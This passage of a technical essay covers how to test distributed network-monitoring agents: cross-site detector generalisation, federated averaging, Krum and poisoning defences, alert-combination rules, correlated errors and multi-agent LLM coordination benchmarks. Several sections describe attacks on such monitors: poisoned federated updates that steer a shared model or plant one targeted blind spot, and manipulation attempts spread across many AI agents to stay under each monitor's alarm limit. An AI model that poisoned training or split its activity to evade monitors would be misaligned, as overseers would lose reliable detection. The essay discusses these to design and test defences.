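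Hakim and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that their decision tree relied most on whether a record lacked a destination port. The port was missing in 40.5% of the attacks in the training network but only 0.42% and 0.09% of those in the other two, so the tree had learned a peculiarity of one laboratory's attacks. The researchers had already replaced exact port numbers with four broad groups to prevent this kind of shortcut, but the detectors still relied on a coarser version of it.

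The score also depends heavily on the mix of traffic. In the same tests, the decision tree's score on the second network rose from 0.13 to 0.53 on a sample labelled balanced, while recall stayed at 97.6%. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 37% of this sample was hostile, so it was not balanced. Flagging everything would again have scored about the same.

Training on some local data can help, but not reliably. With 14,805 labelled records from the first new network, the decision tree's score rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but got worse with more, and another never improved. A company that plans to adapt its detector at each site therefore has to test the adapted version too.

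These figures are a reason for caution, but they don't predict the results at any particular company. Public datasets come from different laboratories, with different recording tools and different attacks, and Hakim and colleagues' second network lacked four of the sixteen inputs. Two branches of one retailer with identical sensors should differ less, but the retailer can find out how much less only by filling in its own table.

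### Detectors that never trained on local data

A large language model that works from written instructions may have no training node. Its closest equivalent is the node whose traffic the developers looked at while they wrote the prompt, picked the examples and set the threshold. The tester should freeze the prompt, examples, threshold and model version, and treat that node as the row of the table.

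To check whether the errors come from missing local knowledge, the tester can repeat the run with a short description of the node in the prompt, such as its backup times and the addresses of authorised scanners. If the errors remain, they have another cause. If they disappear, the model could judge the traffic but did not know what was normal at that node. The company can then supply such a description at every site, provided someone keeps it up to date.

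There is little evidence on such detectors. Atif and Ali cite a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues in which prompted models did substantially worse than models trained for the task, but models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. The same study found that time can matter as much as location. A trained language model's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% on later, unfamiliar attacks in the same network.

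### How federated averaging works

If one node's data is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to train on everyone's. Federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues introduced, does this without moving the raw data. At the end of each round, the server combines the locally trained models:

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w_k is the list of numbers that makes up the model from node k, n_k is the number of records at that node, and n is the total number of records across the K participating nodes.

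To see how federated training can go wrong, suppose the model is a single threshold, w, and the agent raises an alarm when a computer contacts more than w ports in a minute. Node A is an ordinary office with 900 records, and its best threshold is 20. Node B has 100 records and runs inventory software that contacts about 90 ports a minute, so its best threshold is 100. The shared model starts at 40, and local training moves each node's copy halfway to that node's best threshold.

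- Round 1: A sends back 30 and B sends back 70. The average is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34.
- Round 2: starting from 34, A sends 27 and B sends 67. The average is 31.
- Later rounds: the threshold settles at 28, which is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100.

The shared model's threshold of 28 is close to ideal for node A, which holds 90% of the data. At node B, the inventory software triggers an alarm every minute at that threshold, so a model trained only on B's own data would have worked better there.

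Averaging can fail in a second way in real models, which have thousands or billions of numbers. McMahan and colleagues warned that the average of two good neural networks can be arbitrarily bad, because the two may solve the same problem with different internal arrangements. Starting every node from the same shared model largely prevented this in their tests, but the problem returns when the nodes' data differ. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compared the internal circuits that nodes developed for classifying images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between nodes was about 0.80 with similar data and 0.45 with very different data. Each node's own circuits stayed stable from round to round, so local training was working and the nodes had settled on different solutions.

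Moderate differences between nodes' data may do little harm. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), accuracy was slightly lower when the data differed moderately. In the most extreme case, it fell to less than half of what the same method achieved when the nodes had similar data.

### When the shared model is worse for one node

The mean can hide these failures almost completely. In *Federated Learning in the Wild*, Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025) trained a shared detector across 15 nodes to detect denial-of-service attacks. Each node had harmless traffic and one type of attack, a deliberately extreme arrangement. They compared seven training methods, five of which appear here.

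| Method | Mean F1 | Worst node's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (plain federated averaging) | 0.889 | 0.56 |
| SCAFFOLD (corrects each node's drift) | 0.871 | 0.54 |
| FedSBS (chooses nodes partly by expected benefit) | 0.877 | 0.07 |
| FedProx (keeps local models near the shared one) | 0.856 | 0.02 |
| FLAD (gives struggling nodes more training) | 0.978 | 0.95 |

By the mean, FedSBS is slightly better than SCAFFOLD. But one node running FedSBS would have almost no working detector.

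Size explains part of this. The node with the worst FedProx and FedSBS scores had 323 of the 4.1 million training records, so its weight would be under 0.01% in a round with every node present. But the worst node under plain averaging had 161,060 records. Its attack used TCP, which sets up a connection before sending data, while most of the others used UDP, which does not. A node can therefore score poorly because it has few records or because its attack is unusual. For three attacks, Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues found that most methods produced satisfactory local models before averaging but worse models after it.

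FLAD avoids this by having every node score the shared model on its own data in each round. The server then assigns more training to the nodes with low scores and counts all contributions equally. FLAD used about twice as much network traffic as plain averaging (178 megabytes against 90), but the extra traffic is minor with a model this size.

A node should therefore compare three detectors on its own test data: one trained only on local data, the shared one, and the shared one after further local training. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) made this comparison with a next-word prediction model for 80,000 Reddit users. The shared model was worse than the user's own model for 9% of users. Further local training improved the shared model both for users in that 9% and for others. Local training cannot fix every case, though. In *FedAvgIm*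 (2026), which models electrical equipment at several sites, more local training before each averaging step helped the worst-performing site when the sites were fairly similar, but that site stayed far behind when they were very different.

### FedMon: three clusters on one computer

*FedMon* (Zehra, Syed and Faseeha, 2025) applied federated averaging to agents that monitor Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines on which the Kubernetes software runs programs in isolated packages called containers. An agent in each cluster records network events and system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel.

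Two models then score the activity. The first is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal behaviour, so a poor reconstruction suggests something unusual. The clusters train this model together. The second detects outliers and stays local so that each cluster can adapt to its own patterns. The agent logs the activity, slows it down or blocks it, depending on the combined score.

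The test ran the same two standard programs, a web server and a database, on three clusters. The researchers injected cryptocurrency mining into one cluster, data theft into another, and an attempt to open a remote command line into the third. FedMon had 94% precision, 91% recall and an F1 of 0.92, and used over 60% less bandwidth than sending all the data to a central server.

Zehra and colleagues compared this with isolated clusters that shared nothing and with a centralised system that received everyone's features. These are the right baselines, since the first shows whether sharing helps and the second shows what is lost by not pooling the data. But they give no F1 score for either in the text, so the size of the gain is unclear. The text also omits the number of attacks the percentages are based on.

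The paper acknowledges that all three clusters ran on one host and warns that overheads may differ when clusters are far apart. Emulation on one host also hides delays and failures. Because every cluster ran the same programs, normal behaviour was probably similar across them, which is the easy case for a shared model of normal behaviour. The clusters also shared one kernel, and an agent that listens there can pick up its neighbours' system calls unless it filters them out. The paper mentions labelling events by container but not filtering them. If agents did pick up their neighbours' events, a cluster could have learned about an attack on another cluster without any federation.

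The most interesting claim is that clusters benefit from federation even against attacks they have never seen. Testing it requires running each of the three attacks in each of the three clusters, with and without federation. The published protocol covers only three of these nine pairings, those in which each cluster faces its own attack.

### Poisoned updates and the Krum defence

Shared training also gives each node a way to damage the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker can dictate the result of any weighted average. Suppose three nodes have equal weight, and the two honest ones send port thresholds of 28 and 30. The attacker can set the shared threshold to 1,000 by sending 2,942, because (28 + 30 + 2,942) / 3 = 1,000, and every node will then ignore almost all scans.

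Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which picks one update instead of averaging them all. With n nodes and up to f attackers, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The update with the lowest score becomes the shared model. With five nodes and one attacker, each score uses the two nearest updates. If the honest updates are 26, 28, 29 and 33 and the attacker's is 2,942, the honest updates score 13, 5, 10 and 41 and the attacker's scores in the millions, so Krum picks 28.

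The proof requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of nodes and f is the number of attackers, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five nodes. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and don't vary too much. Nodes that differ from one another violate this assumption, no matter how many there are.

FedMon's poisoning test had three clusters and one attacker. Plain averaging got worse after the attack in round 3, while Krum kept its accuracy. Krum's original guarantee requires more than four nodes when there is one attacker, so it does not cover this result. The original formula also cannot rank the nodes at this size. The number of neighbours is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so every score is zero, and the tie-breaking rule picks whichever node comes first in the list.

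FedMon's software probably handled this case more sensibly. It used the Flower framework, although the paper does not give the version or settings. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), Krum always uses at least one neighbour and does not check the condition. With three nodes, it picks an update from the closest pair, which works if the honest nodes' updates are close together and the attacker's is far from them.

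A weaker guarantee exists for this case. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, analyse a variant of Krum that needs only n > 2f. The variant discards one fewer distant update than the original (*Fixing by Mixing*, 2023), so with three nodes and one attacker it also uses one neighbour. The squared distance between its choice and the honest average is at most about 11.7 times the variance of the honest updates. If the honest thresholds are 28 and 30, the error is at most 3.4. If they are 20 and 100, as at nodes A and B, the error could be as much as 137, so the guarantee offers no protection.

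Krum can also fail when its original condition is met. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes an attack by one of ten nodes, well within Krum's limit. The attacker kept its updates close to normal ones, and Krum selected them in 26 of 40 rounds. The final model performed well overall but still made the error the attacker wanted. A similar attack on a monitoring agent could produce a detector that has excellent overall scores but misses one kind of intrusion.

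Krum can also reduce accuracy when there are no attackers, because it can reject updates from honest but unusual nodes. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained models to recognise handwritten digits on 20 honest nodes whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and Krum 89.90%. They then had five of 25 nodes copy one honest node's updates, which no filter can detect from the updates alone. Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while plain averaging reached 93%. They propose averaging small random groups of updates before applying Krum, so that it is less likely to exclude unusual nodes.

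Other defences have the same problem. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with a median, the share of Reddit users who were better off training alone rose from 9% to 52%. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds a similar conflict with a median-based defence on network traffic, and calls for methods that distinguish unusual but legitimate updates from malicious ones.

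A poisoning test should therefore include a run with the defence on and no attacker, to see which nodes the defence harms. The runs with an attacker should cover extreme updates, copied updates, and updates designed to hide one type of attack, and each node should take a turn as the attacker.

### Noticing a failing node without labels

All these tests need labelled data, which a new site rarely has. Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, proposes the Attribute Reliability Monitor, a warning system that works without labelled data. It was built for satellites, where a language model describes what each image contains. The monitor keeps a separate record for each attribute, such as cloud or water, so that an agent can stop relying on one attribute and keep using the others.

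In the version Mousist tested, the system asks for the same description in six wordings and measures how much the answers disagree. It compares this disagreement with the level during a reference period of clean images. Above-normal disagreement about an attribute adds to that attribute's running total, and normal disagreement reduces it. When the total passes a fixed limit, the agent stops using the attribute.

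Mousist degraded the images step by step, with mixed results. Adding stripes raised the average error for ice and snow from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points, and the monitor disabled that attribute early. The error for clouds rose from 12.8 to 15.0 without triggering an alarm. When the images were blurred, the monitor disabled ice and snow even though its average error had fallen slightly. Disagreement among a model's six answers is a reason to check the model, but all six can also agree on a wrong answer.

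Mousist proposes keeping a separate history and reference period for each satellite or operating context when deploying on many nodes. Two satellites could then use the same model, and if one had a damaged camera, only that satellite would stop using its cloud estimates. The experiment did not test this. It used one model and 135 overlapping image patches from 15 scenes, and Mousist leaves evaluation across distributed platforms to future work.

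A network monitoring agent could use the same method, for example by asking the model in six ways whether a connection is part of a scan. The reference period would be the weak point at a new site. If the model misjudges local traffic from the first day, the monitor will treat the early level of disagreement as normal and react only if disagreement increases. A new node therefore still needs a small labelled sample before anyone relies on its judgments.

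## Combining the reports of many agents

When several agents watch a network, the controller needs a rule for when their combined reports should trigger an alert. Engineers began studying this problem, called distributed detection, for radar in the 1980s. They found that the best alarm threshold for one agent depends on the other agents' thresholds and on the rule that combines their reports. A threshold chosen in a single-node test can therefore be wrong for the network, even if every agent performs as it did in the test.

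Suppose ten agents report to a controller once an hour. Each agent has a 0.90 probability of reporting an attack within its view, and a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm when there is no attack within its view. If their errors are independent, all ten agents correctly raise no alarm in 59.9% of hours without an attack (0.95^10). A controller that alerts on any report will give a false alert in the other 40%. Over a day without attacks, that is nearly ten false alerts, compared with about one from a single agent.

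### Why thresholds depend on each other

Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, analysed two detectors that share a goal but decide separately, assuming that their measurements are independent once we know whether a target is present. According to Sandell (1984), in *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory*, the best strategy under this assumption is for each detector to use a threshold, and the designer must find the two thresholds by solving two equations simultaneously.

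In the example of ten agents, if the controller alerts on any report, one agent's report makes a difference only when the other nine are silent. In a quiet hour, they are all silent 63% of the time (0.95^9), so most of this agent's false alarms cause an extra false alert. During an attack that all ten can see, the other nine are all silent one time in a billion (0.1^9), so this agent's correct report almost never changes the outcome. It should therefore require much stronger evidence before reporting than it would alone. But if the other nine became stricter, they would miss more attacks, and this agent should then become less strict.

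Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, gives a general condition for the best local rule. When the controller alerts on any report, the condition says that an agent should report if

L > (P(quiet) × cost of a false alert × P(others silent in a quiet hour)) / (P(attack) × cost of a missed attack × P(others silent during an attack)).

L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the agent's data during an attack divided by its probability in a quiet hour. A single-node test does not provide the two probabilities about the other agents. Tsitsiklis warns that the best messages for the network can be very poor as local decisions, so the right agent for a network might fail a single-node test.

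Even identical agents may need different thresholds. Tenney and Sandell gave an example in which the penalty for two wrong decisions is more than twice the penalty for one, which gives the detectors a reason to use different thresholds. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives another example, which counts only errors in the final decision. In monitoring terms, two agents each get a low, medium or high reading. In a quiet hour, the reading is low 80% of the time, medium 20% of the time and never high. During an attack, all three readings are equally likely. Attacks and quiet hours are equally common, and the controller alerts if either agent reports.

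| When the agents report | False alerts in quiet hours | Missed attacks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on medium or high | 36% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| Both on high only | 0% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| One on medium or high, the other on high only | 20% | 22.2% | 21.1% |

The mixed pair makes the fewest errors, although both agents receive the same kind of data.

Identical thresholds are good enough in some cases. *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* (Irving and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proved that two sensors looking for a known signal in independent, normally distributed noise do as well with the same threshold as with different ones. Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that, for yes-or-no reports about two possibilities, identical thresholds become nearly as good as any others as the number of sensors grows. With M possibilities, the sensors may need up to M(M − 1)/2 different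 rules, so agents that must distinguish quiet traffic, a port scan and data theft may need three.

The 1987 result assumes that all sensors have the same chance of seeing the event and that their errors are independent. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, say that independence is reasonable when errors come from each sensor's limited accuracy, but can fail when sensors share outside noise. When independence fails, finding the best thresholds quickly becomes too hard to compute. As a practical shortcut, they describe adjusting one sensor's threshold while holding the others fixed, then moving on to the next. No step makes the network worse, but the process can stop before it reaches the best combination.

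### Requiring several reports

The usual response to too many false alerts is to require several reports. With ten independent agents, the probabilities in a quiet hour are:

- no reports: 0.95^10 = 59.9%
- one report: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 31.5%
- two reports: 45 × 0.05² × 0.95^8 = 7.5%
- three or more: the remaining 1.2%

Requiring three reports cuts false alerts from nearly ten a day to about one every three or four days. The network will still catch almost every attack that all ten agents can see.

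But many attacks are visible to only a few agents. If only two can see an attack, the controller gets three reports only if at least one of the other eight happens to raise a false alarm in the same hour. There are three ways to reach three reports:

- Both agents report the attack (81%), and at least one of the other eight raises a false alarm (33.7%). Together: 27.3%.
- One of the two reports it (18%), and at least two others raise false alarms (5.7%). Together: 1.0%.
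- Neither reports it (1%), and at least three others raise false alarms (0.6%). Together: less than 0.01%.

The network catches the attack about 28% of the time, although each of the two agents that can see it would catch it 90% of the time.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common attacks are, as it does at a single node. Suppose one attack occurs every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. A controller that requires three reports gives about 11.5 false alerts in the other 999 hours. Even if it always catches the attack, only about 8% of its alerts (1 in 12.5) are real.

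| Reports required | False alerts in quiet hours | Caught if two agents can see it | Real alerts if ten can see it | Real alerts if two can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Two | 8.6% | 87% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Three | 1.2% | 28% | 8.0% | 2.4% |

Other designs can do much better at the same rate of false alerts. One is to make each agent stricter and have the network alert when any agent reports. To keep the network's rate at 1.2%, each agent's false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to about 0.12%. If the agents' scores follow bell curves with the same spread in quiet hours and during attacks, each agent detects only 45% of the attacks it can see, but the network catches 70% of attacks that two agents can see and 99.8% of attacks that all ten can see. A tester who looked at only one node would probably reject an agent that misses more than half of the attacks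 it can see, although it makes this network far better.

Another design groups agents by what they can see. Suppose the ten agents form five pairs, each watching a different server, and the controller alerts only if both agents in a pair report in the same hour. One pair gives a false alert in 0.25% of quiet hours (0.05²), and the five pairs together give one in 1.2%. The network catches 81% of attacks on a single server (0.9²), compared with 28% when it requires any three reports. This depends on both agents in a pair being able to see the same attack. If an attack is instead visible to one agent in each of two pairs, the network catches it only about 9% of the time.

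*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) generalised this idea by weighting each report by the detector's reliability. If an agent detects a share d of attacks and has a false-alarm rate f, its report adds ln(d/f) to a total and its silence adds ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)). The controller alerts when the total passes a limit that depends on how common attacks are and how harmful missed attacks and false alarms are. In the example, a report adds 2.89 and silence subtracts 2.25. An agent that can't see the attack has d = f, so both its weights are zero and its silence doesn't lower the total.

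This weighting works well only if the figures that go into it are accurate. If the controller assumes that all ten agents can see every attack, that one hour in 1,000 contains an attack, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it will require six reports. It would then almost never catch an attack that only two agents can see.

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested several rules for combining three detectors inside one monitoring agent, rather than agents on different nodes. The detectors were a set of fixed text patterns, a check for suspicious sequences of messages, and the language model Gemma 4 12B. The test data were 500 attack messages and 500 harmless ones, all synthetic.

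| Rule | Attacks caught (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 |
| Any detector | 419 | 84 |
| At least two of the three | 158 | 23 |
| Both patterns and language model | 130 | 23 |
| Two precise patterns can flag alone; the model decides the rest | 419 | 57 |

Adding detectors to Gemma did not help, because Gemma already caught everything they caught. Requiring agreement was much worse, since the weaker detectors could outvote the stronger one. With Qwen3 8B, a more cautious model, alerting whenever any detector flagged an attack raised attacks caught from 217 to 276, but also raised false alarms from 11 to 58.

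Much of Qwen3's weakness came from using the same thresholds as Gemma. Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds for Qwen3 on half the messages and tested them on the other half. Detection rose from 40% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A company that runs different models at different nodes should therefore set each model's thresholds separately before comparing combination rules.

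### When agents make the same mistakes

So far the ten agents have made independent errors, but Gosmar and Dahl's results show that real detectors' errors can be far from independent. The text patterns flagged 10% of harmless messages and Gemma flagged 11.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged about six of the same 500 messages, but both flagged 23. The test made this overlap more likely because some harmless messages deliberately contained phrases typical of attacks. However, monitoring agents on real networks also meet harmless events, such as backups, that look hostile to all of them.

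A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of agents. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, each with error variance V, and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is V × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent agents would achieve the same variance with only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

agents. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

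The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to alerts. Suppose that in half of all hours the ten agents react to the same thing and reach the same verdict, and that in the other half they err independently. The correlation between any two agents' false alarms is then 0.5. A controller that requires three reports gives false alerts in 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1.15% = 3.1% of quiet hours, nearly three times the rate expected if the agents always erred independently. It also misses 5% of attacks that all ten agents can see, instead of practically none. If the controller alerts on any report, correlation reduces false alerts from 40% to 23% of quiet hours, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer hours.

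The correlation alone does not determine how often a controller gives false alerts. In another common model, the agents' shared false-alarm rate varies from hour to hour around an average of 5%. With the same correlation of 0.5, a controller that requires three reports then gives false alerts in 7.2% of quiet hours. A tester should therefore count how often several agents report together instead of relying on the correlation.

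Using different language models at different nodes may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. These models are now outdated, but the link with accuracy is a reason not to assume that newer models make more varied mistakes. Copies of a single model are likely to make even more similar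 mistakes than different models do.

The 60% describes only cases where both models are wrong, whereas the r in the formula also depends on how often they are wrong together. Two agents that answer only "attack" or "no attack" always agree when both are wrong, even if their errors are independent. To find r, the tester has to count shared errors. If each of two agents misses 10% of attacks and both miss the same 5.5%, then r = (0.055 − 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

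*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes both effects. The measure divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For the two agents above, the result is 5.5/14.5, or 38%, compared with 5% for independent errors.

### Counting the same evidence twice

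Agents can also appear to agree because they are repeating each other. Suppose agents A and B independently measure the delay on a link, each with an error variance of 4. A controller that averages the two estimates gets a variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2. Now suppose A also sends its estimate to B, and B averages it with its own and sends the controller the result as a new estimate with variance 2. The controller combines this with A's original estimate and calculates a variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1.33, which is a third lower than before even though there is no new data.

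The estimate has become worse because the controller has counted A twice and B once, which makes the true variance (2² × 4 + 1² × 4)/3² = 2.22. If agents keep exchanging merged estimates, the calculated variance can shrink towards zero while the true error stays much the same.

A rule that requires three reports also fails in this way if two neighbours pass on every report as their own. One agent's false alarm then looks like three independent reports, and the network again raises false alerts in 40% of quiet hours. Agents that discuss a case before reporting it cause a similar problem, because their reports are no longer independent.

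The most direct remedy is to attach an identifier to each original measurement so that the controller counts it only once. This makes messages larger, and in a federated deployment it may reveal more about a site than its owner wants to share. It also fails if agents send only merged estimates and discard the measurements behind them.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, works without knowing how the estimates are related. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances V₁ and V₂, it chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

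1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

x = V × (w × x₁/V₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/V₂).

Because the weights add up to 1, the controller can't gain confidence by counting the same evidence again. If the original variances don't understate the errors, the combined variance won't either, however correlated the errors are. In the example, the controller has A's estimate with variance 4 and the merged estimate with variance 2. V is smallest when w = 0, which keeps only the merged estimate and gives the correct variance of 2.

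Covariance intersection discards useful information when the estimates are independent. For two independent estimates of variance 4, it gives a variance of 4, while ordinary averaging would correctly give 2. It is more useful when each agent measures a different quantity more precisely. Suppose one agent measures delay with variance 1 and packet loss with variance 9, and another does the reverse. With w = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 for both quantities. If the agents were known to be independent, averaging weighted by inverse variance would give 0.9.

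### Patterns that separate monitors miss

A combination rule can use only what the agents send, so it can miss problems that their reports leave out. In a scenario from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, for example, customer-service cases circle in a system of 45 AI agents, split into three groups of 15. The scenario was constructed with the help of generative AI and does not describe a real company.

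In the scenario, general support passes 13% of its cases to the technical agents, up from the usual 12%, and the technical agents pass 19% of theirs to senior specialists, up from 18%. These changes are 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations from normal, below the alarm limit of 2. The account management group also looks normal. Yet 18% of all contacts are supposedly being passed in circles between agents, with each going through an average of five.

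Combining the three groups' scores would not solve the problem. If account management's score is zero, the standard way to pool independent scores gives (1.1 + 1.3 + 0)/√3 = 1.4, which is still below the limit. The controller needs a case number that stays the same across groups to count the cases that return to an earlier group. The scenario's joint analysis, which tracks cases between agents, finds a deviation of 4.2.

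The scenario's figures are inconsistent, so they can't show how common such loops are. In the scenario, 8,100 of 45,000 weekly contacts enter loops. But each loop begins when general support passes a case to the technical agents, and it passes them only 13% of its cases, so at most 5,850 contacts could enter one.

The same document describes an attacker who spreads 100 attempts to manipulate AI agents across 45 of them. Each agent receives about two attempts, which keeps its violation rate near 1%, below a 3% alarm limit. A port scan spread over many servers would escape notice in the same way. Combining alerts would not reveal the scan, because no agent would raise one. The agents would have to send the controller counts of suspicious events that fall below their own alarm limits, along with the source addresses, so that it could add them up. If the agents have separate owners, those owners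 may be unwilling to share these counts and addresses.

### What to measure before fixing the rule

The tester needs data from several agents running at the same time. For the ten agents in the example, the work could go as follows:

1. Record each agent's scores as well as its verdicts, so that it is possible to calculate detection and false-alarm rates at many thresholds. A single pair of figures, such as 90% and 5%, is not enough to choose the thresholds and the combination rule together.
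2. Run each type of attack and list which agents receive any trace of it. An agent that receives a trace but stays silent has missed the attack, while an agent that receives none could not have caught it.
3. Count how many agents report in each quiet hour. Independent errors predict about 599 hours with no reports, 315 with one, 75 with two and 11 or 12 with three or more in every 1,000. Extra hours with many reports suggest shared errors or repeated evidence.
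4. Count how many of the agents that could see each attack missed it, because agents that rarely share false alarms may still share blind spots.
5. Send one marked report from each agent and count how many times the controller receives it as separate evidence.
6. Estimate how often attacks occur, and ask the administrators how many alerts they can investigate in a day. Use both figures to calculate the share of real alerts and the workload for each candidate rule.
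7. Choose the thresholds and the rule on one part of the data, then test them once on a later part. Trying many rules on the same data will make one look good by chance.

The third step takes the most time. Even after 1,000 quiet hours, or about six weeks, a count of twelve false alerts is consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 2.1%. If the administrators can't wait that long, they can start with a cautious rule and recalculate the rate as more quiet hours accumulate.

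## Testing whether agents can share evidence and agree

A controller with a fixed rule can only add up the reports it receives. Agents built on language models can also write to each other, ask questions and agree on a verdict. These exchanges could recover evidence that a fixed rule ignores, if the agents share the relevant facts and act on what they are told. Researchers have tested this by giving groups of agents problems and scoring their answers.

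### Five coordination tasks

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from five standard problems in distributed computing. Each agent is a language model that can write only to its neighbours in a network. All agents write at the same time and read their neighbours' messages in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives a final answer, and the run succeeds only if all the answers are consistent with one another.

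| Task | What the agents must do | A monitoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All give the same answer, 0 or 1 | Agree whether an incident is under way |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent answers that it is the leader | Choose one agent to respond to an attack |
| Colouring | Each agent picks a group that none of its neighbours picks | Restart linked machines at different times |
| Matching | Form pairs, with no two neighbours both left over | Give agents partners that can take over from them |
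| Vertex cover | Pick coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | Pick agents to record traffic so that every link has a recorder |

Leader election is one example of what the agents have to work out. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eve stand in a row, and each can message only its neighbors. They could agree that the agent whose name comes first alphabetically leads. Each agent then passes on the alphabetically first name it has heard. Ana's name reaches Eve after four rounds, and only Ana answers yes when asked whether she is the leader. The row's diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant agents, is four. For leader election and consensus, the benchmark allows one round more than twice the diameter. That gives nine rounds here, enough for a message to cross the row and a reply to come back.

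A short conventional program can follow this rule without mistakes, so a company that needs one agent to respond should write the rule into its software. The benchmark is more informative about situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

The main test used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 80% of the problems on average, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku came last with 26%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than half of the vertex cover problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to how current agents perform.

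The consensus task requires only that the agents give the same answer, and either answer will do. Half of the ten models succeeded at least 99% of the time, but monitoring agents that all answered "no incident" during a break-in would also pass. Copies of one model might also choose the same answer by default. A tester can check for this by blocking all messages and running the task again. If the agents still agree 99% of the time, their agreement does not depend on discussion.

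Grötschla and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents. Scores fell as the networks grew, and at 100 agents the model solved almost nothing. Part of the fall comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If each agent does its part correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, a network of four would succeed 81% of the time, but a network of 100 would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A large network can therefore score near zero even when its individual agents are quite reliable.

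The agents' messages show other causes. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours what it was. Agents usually believed what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. They sometimes noticed that two neighbours had made conflicting choices and helped them resolve the conflict.

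### What the topology changes

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran the same tasks as part of the MAFBench benchmark. They kept the model fixed and varied the topology, in networks of 4 to 100 agents. In large networks, success ranged from above 90% to below 30% depending on whether the topology suited the task. They do not name the model for this test in the main text, and they ran each configuration only once.

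Agents did well at colouring in most topologies because each agent needs to know only its neighbours' choices. With 100 agents, they scored 0.97 in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links. They scored about as well in small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long shortcuts, but produced nearly twice as much text. Agents in these two topologies never elected a single leader at any network size. Agents linked to those nearest to them on a map did elect one in moderate and large networks, but failed completely at matching in large ones.

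Agents reached consensus consistently only when each could message every other agent directly. These fully connected groups agreed in three rounds, whatever their size. Orogat and colleagues argue that sparse networks fail because each agent has to hear from all the others within the allowed rounds.

I doubt this is the whole explanation, because the number of rounds was again twice the diameter plus one, which is enough for every agent's message to reach every other agent if the agents in between pass it on.

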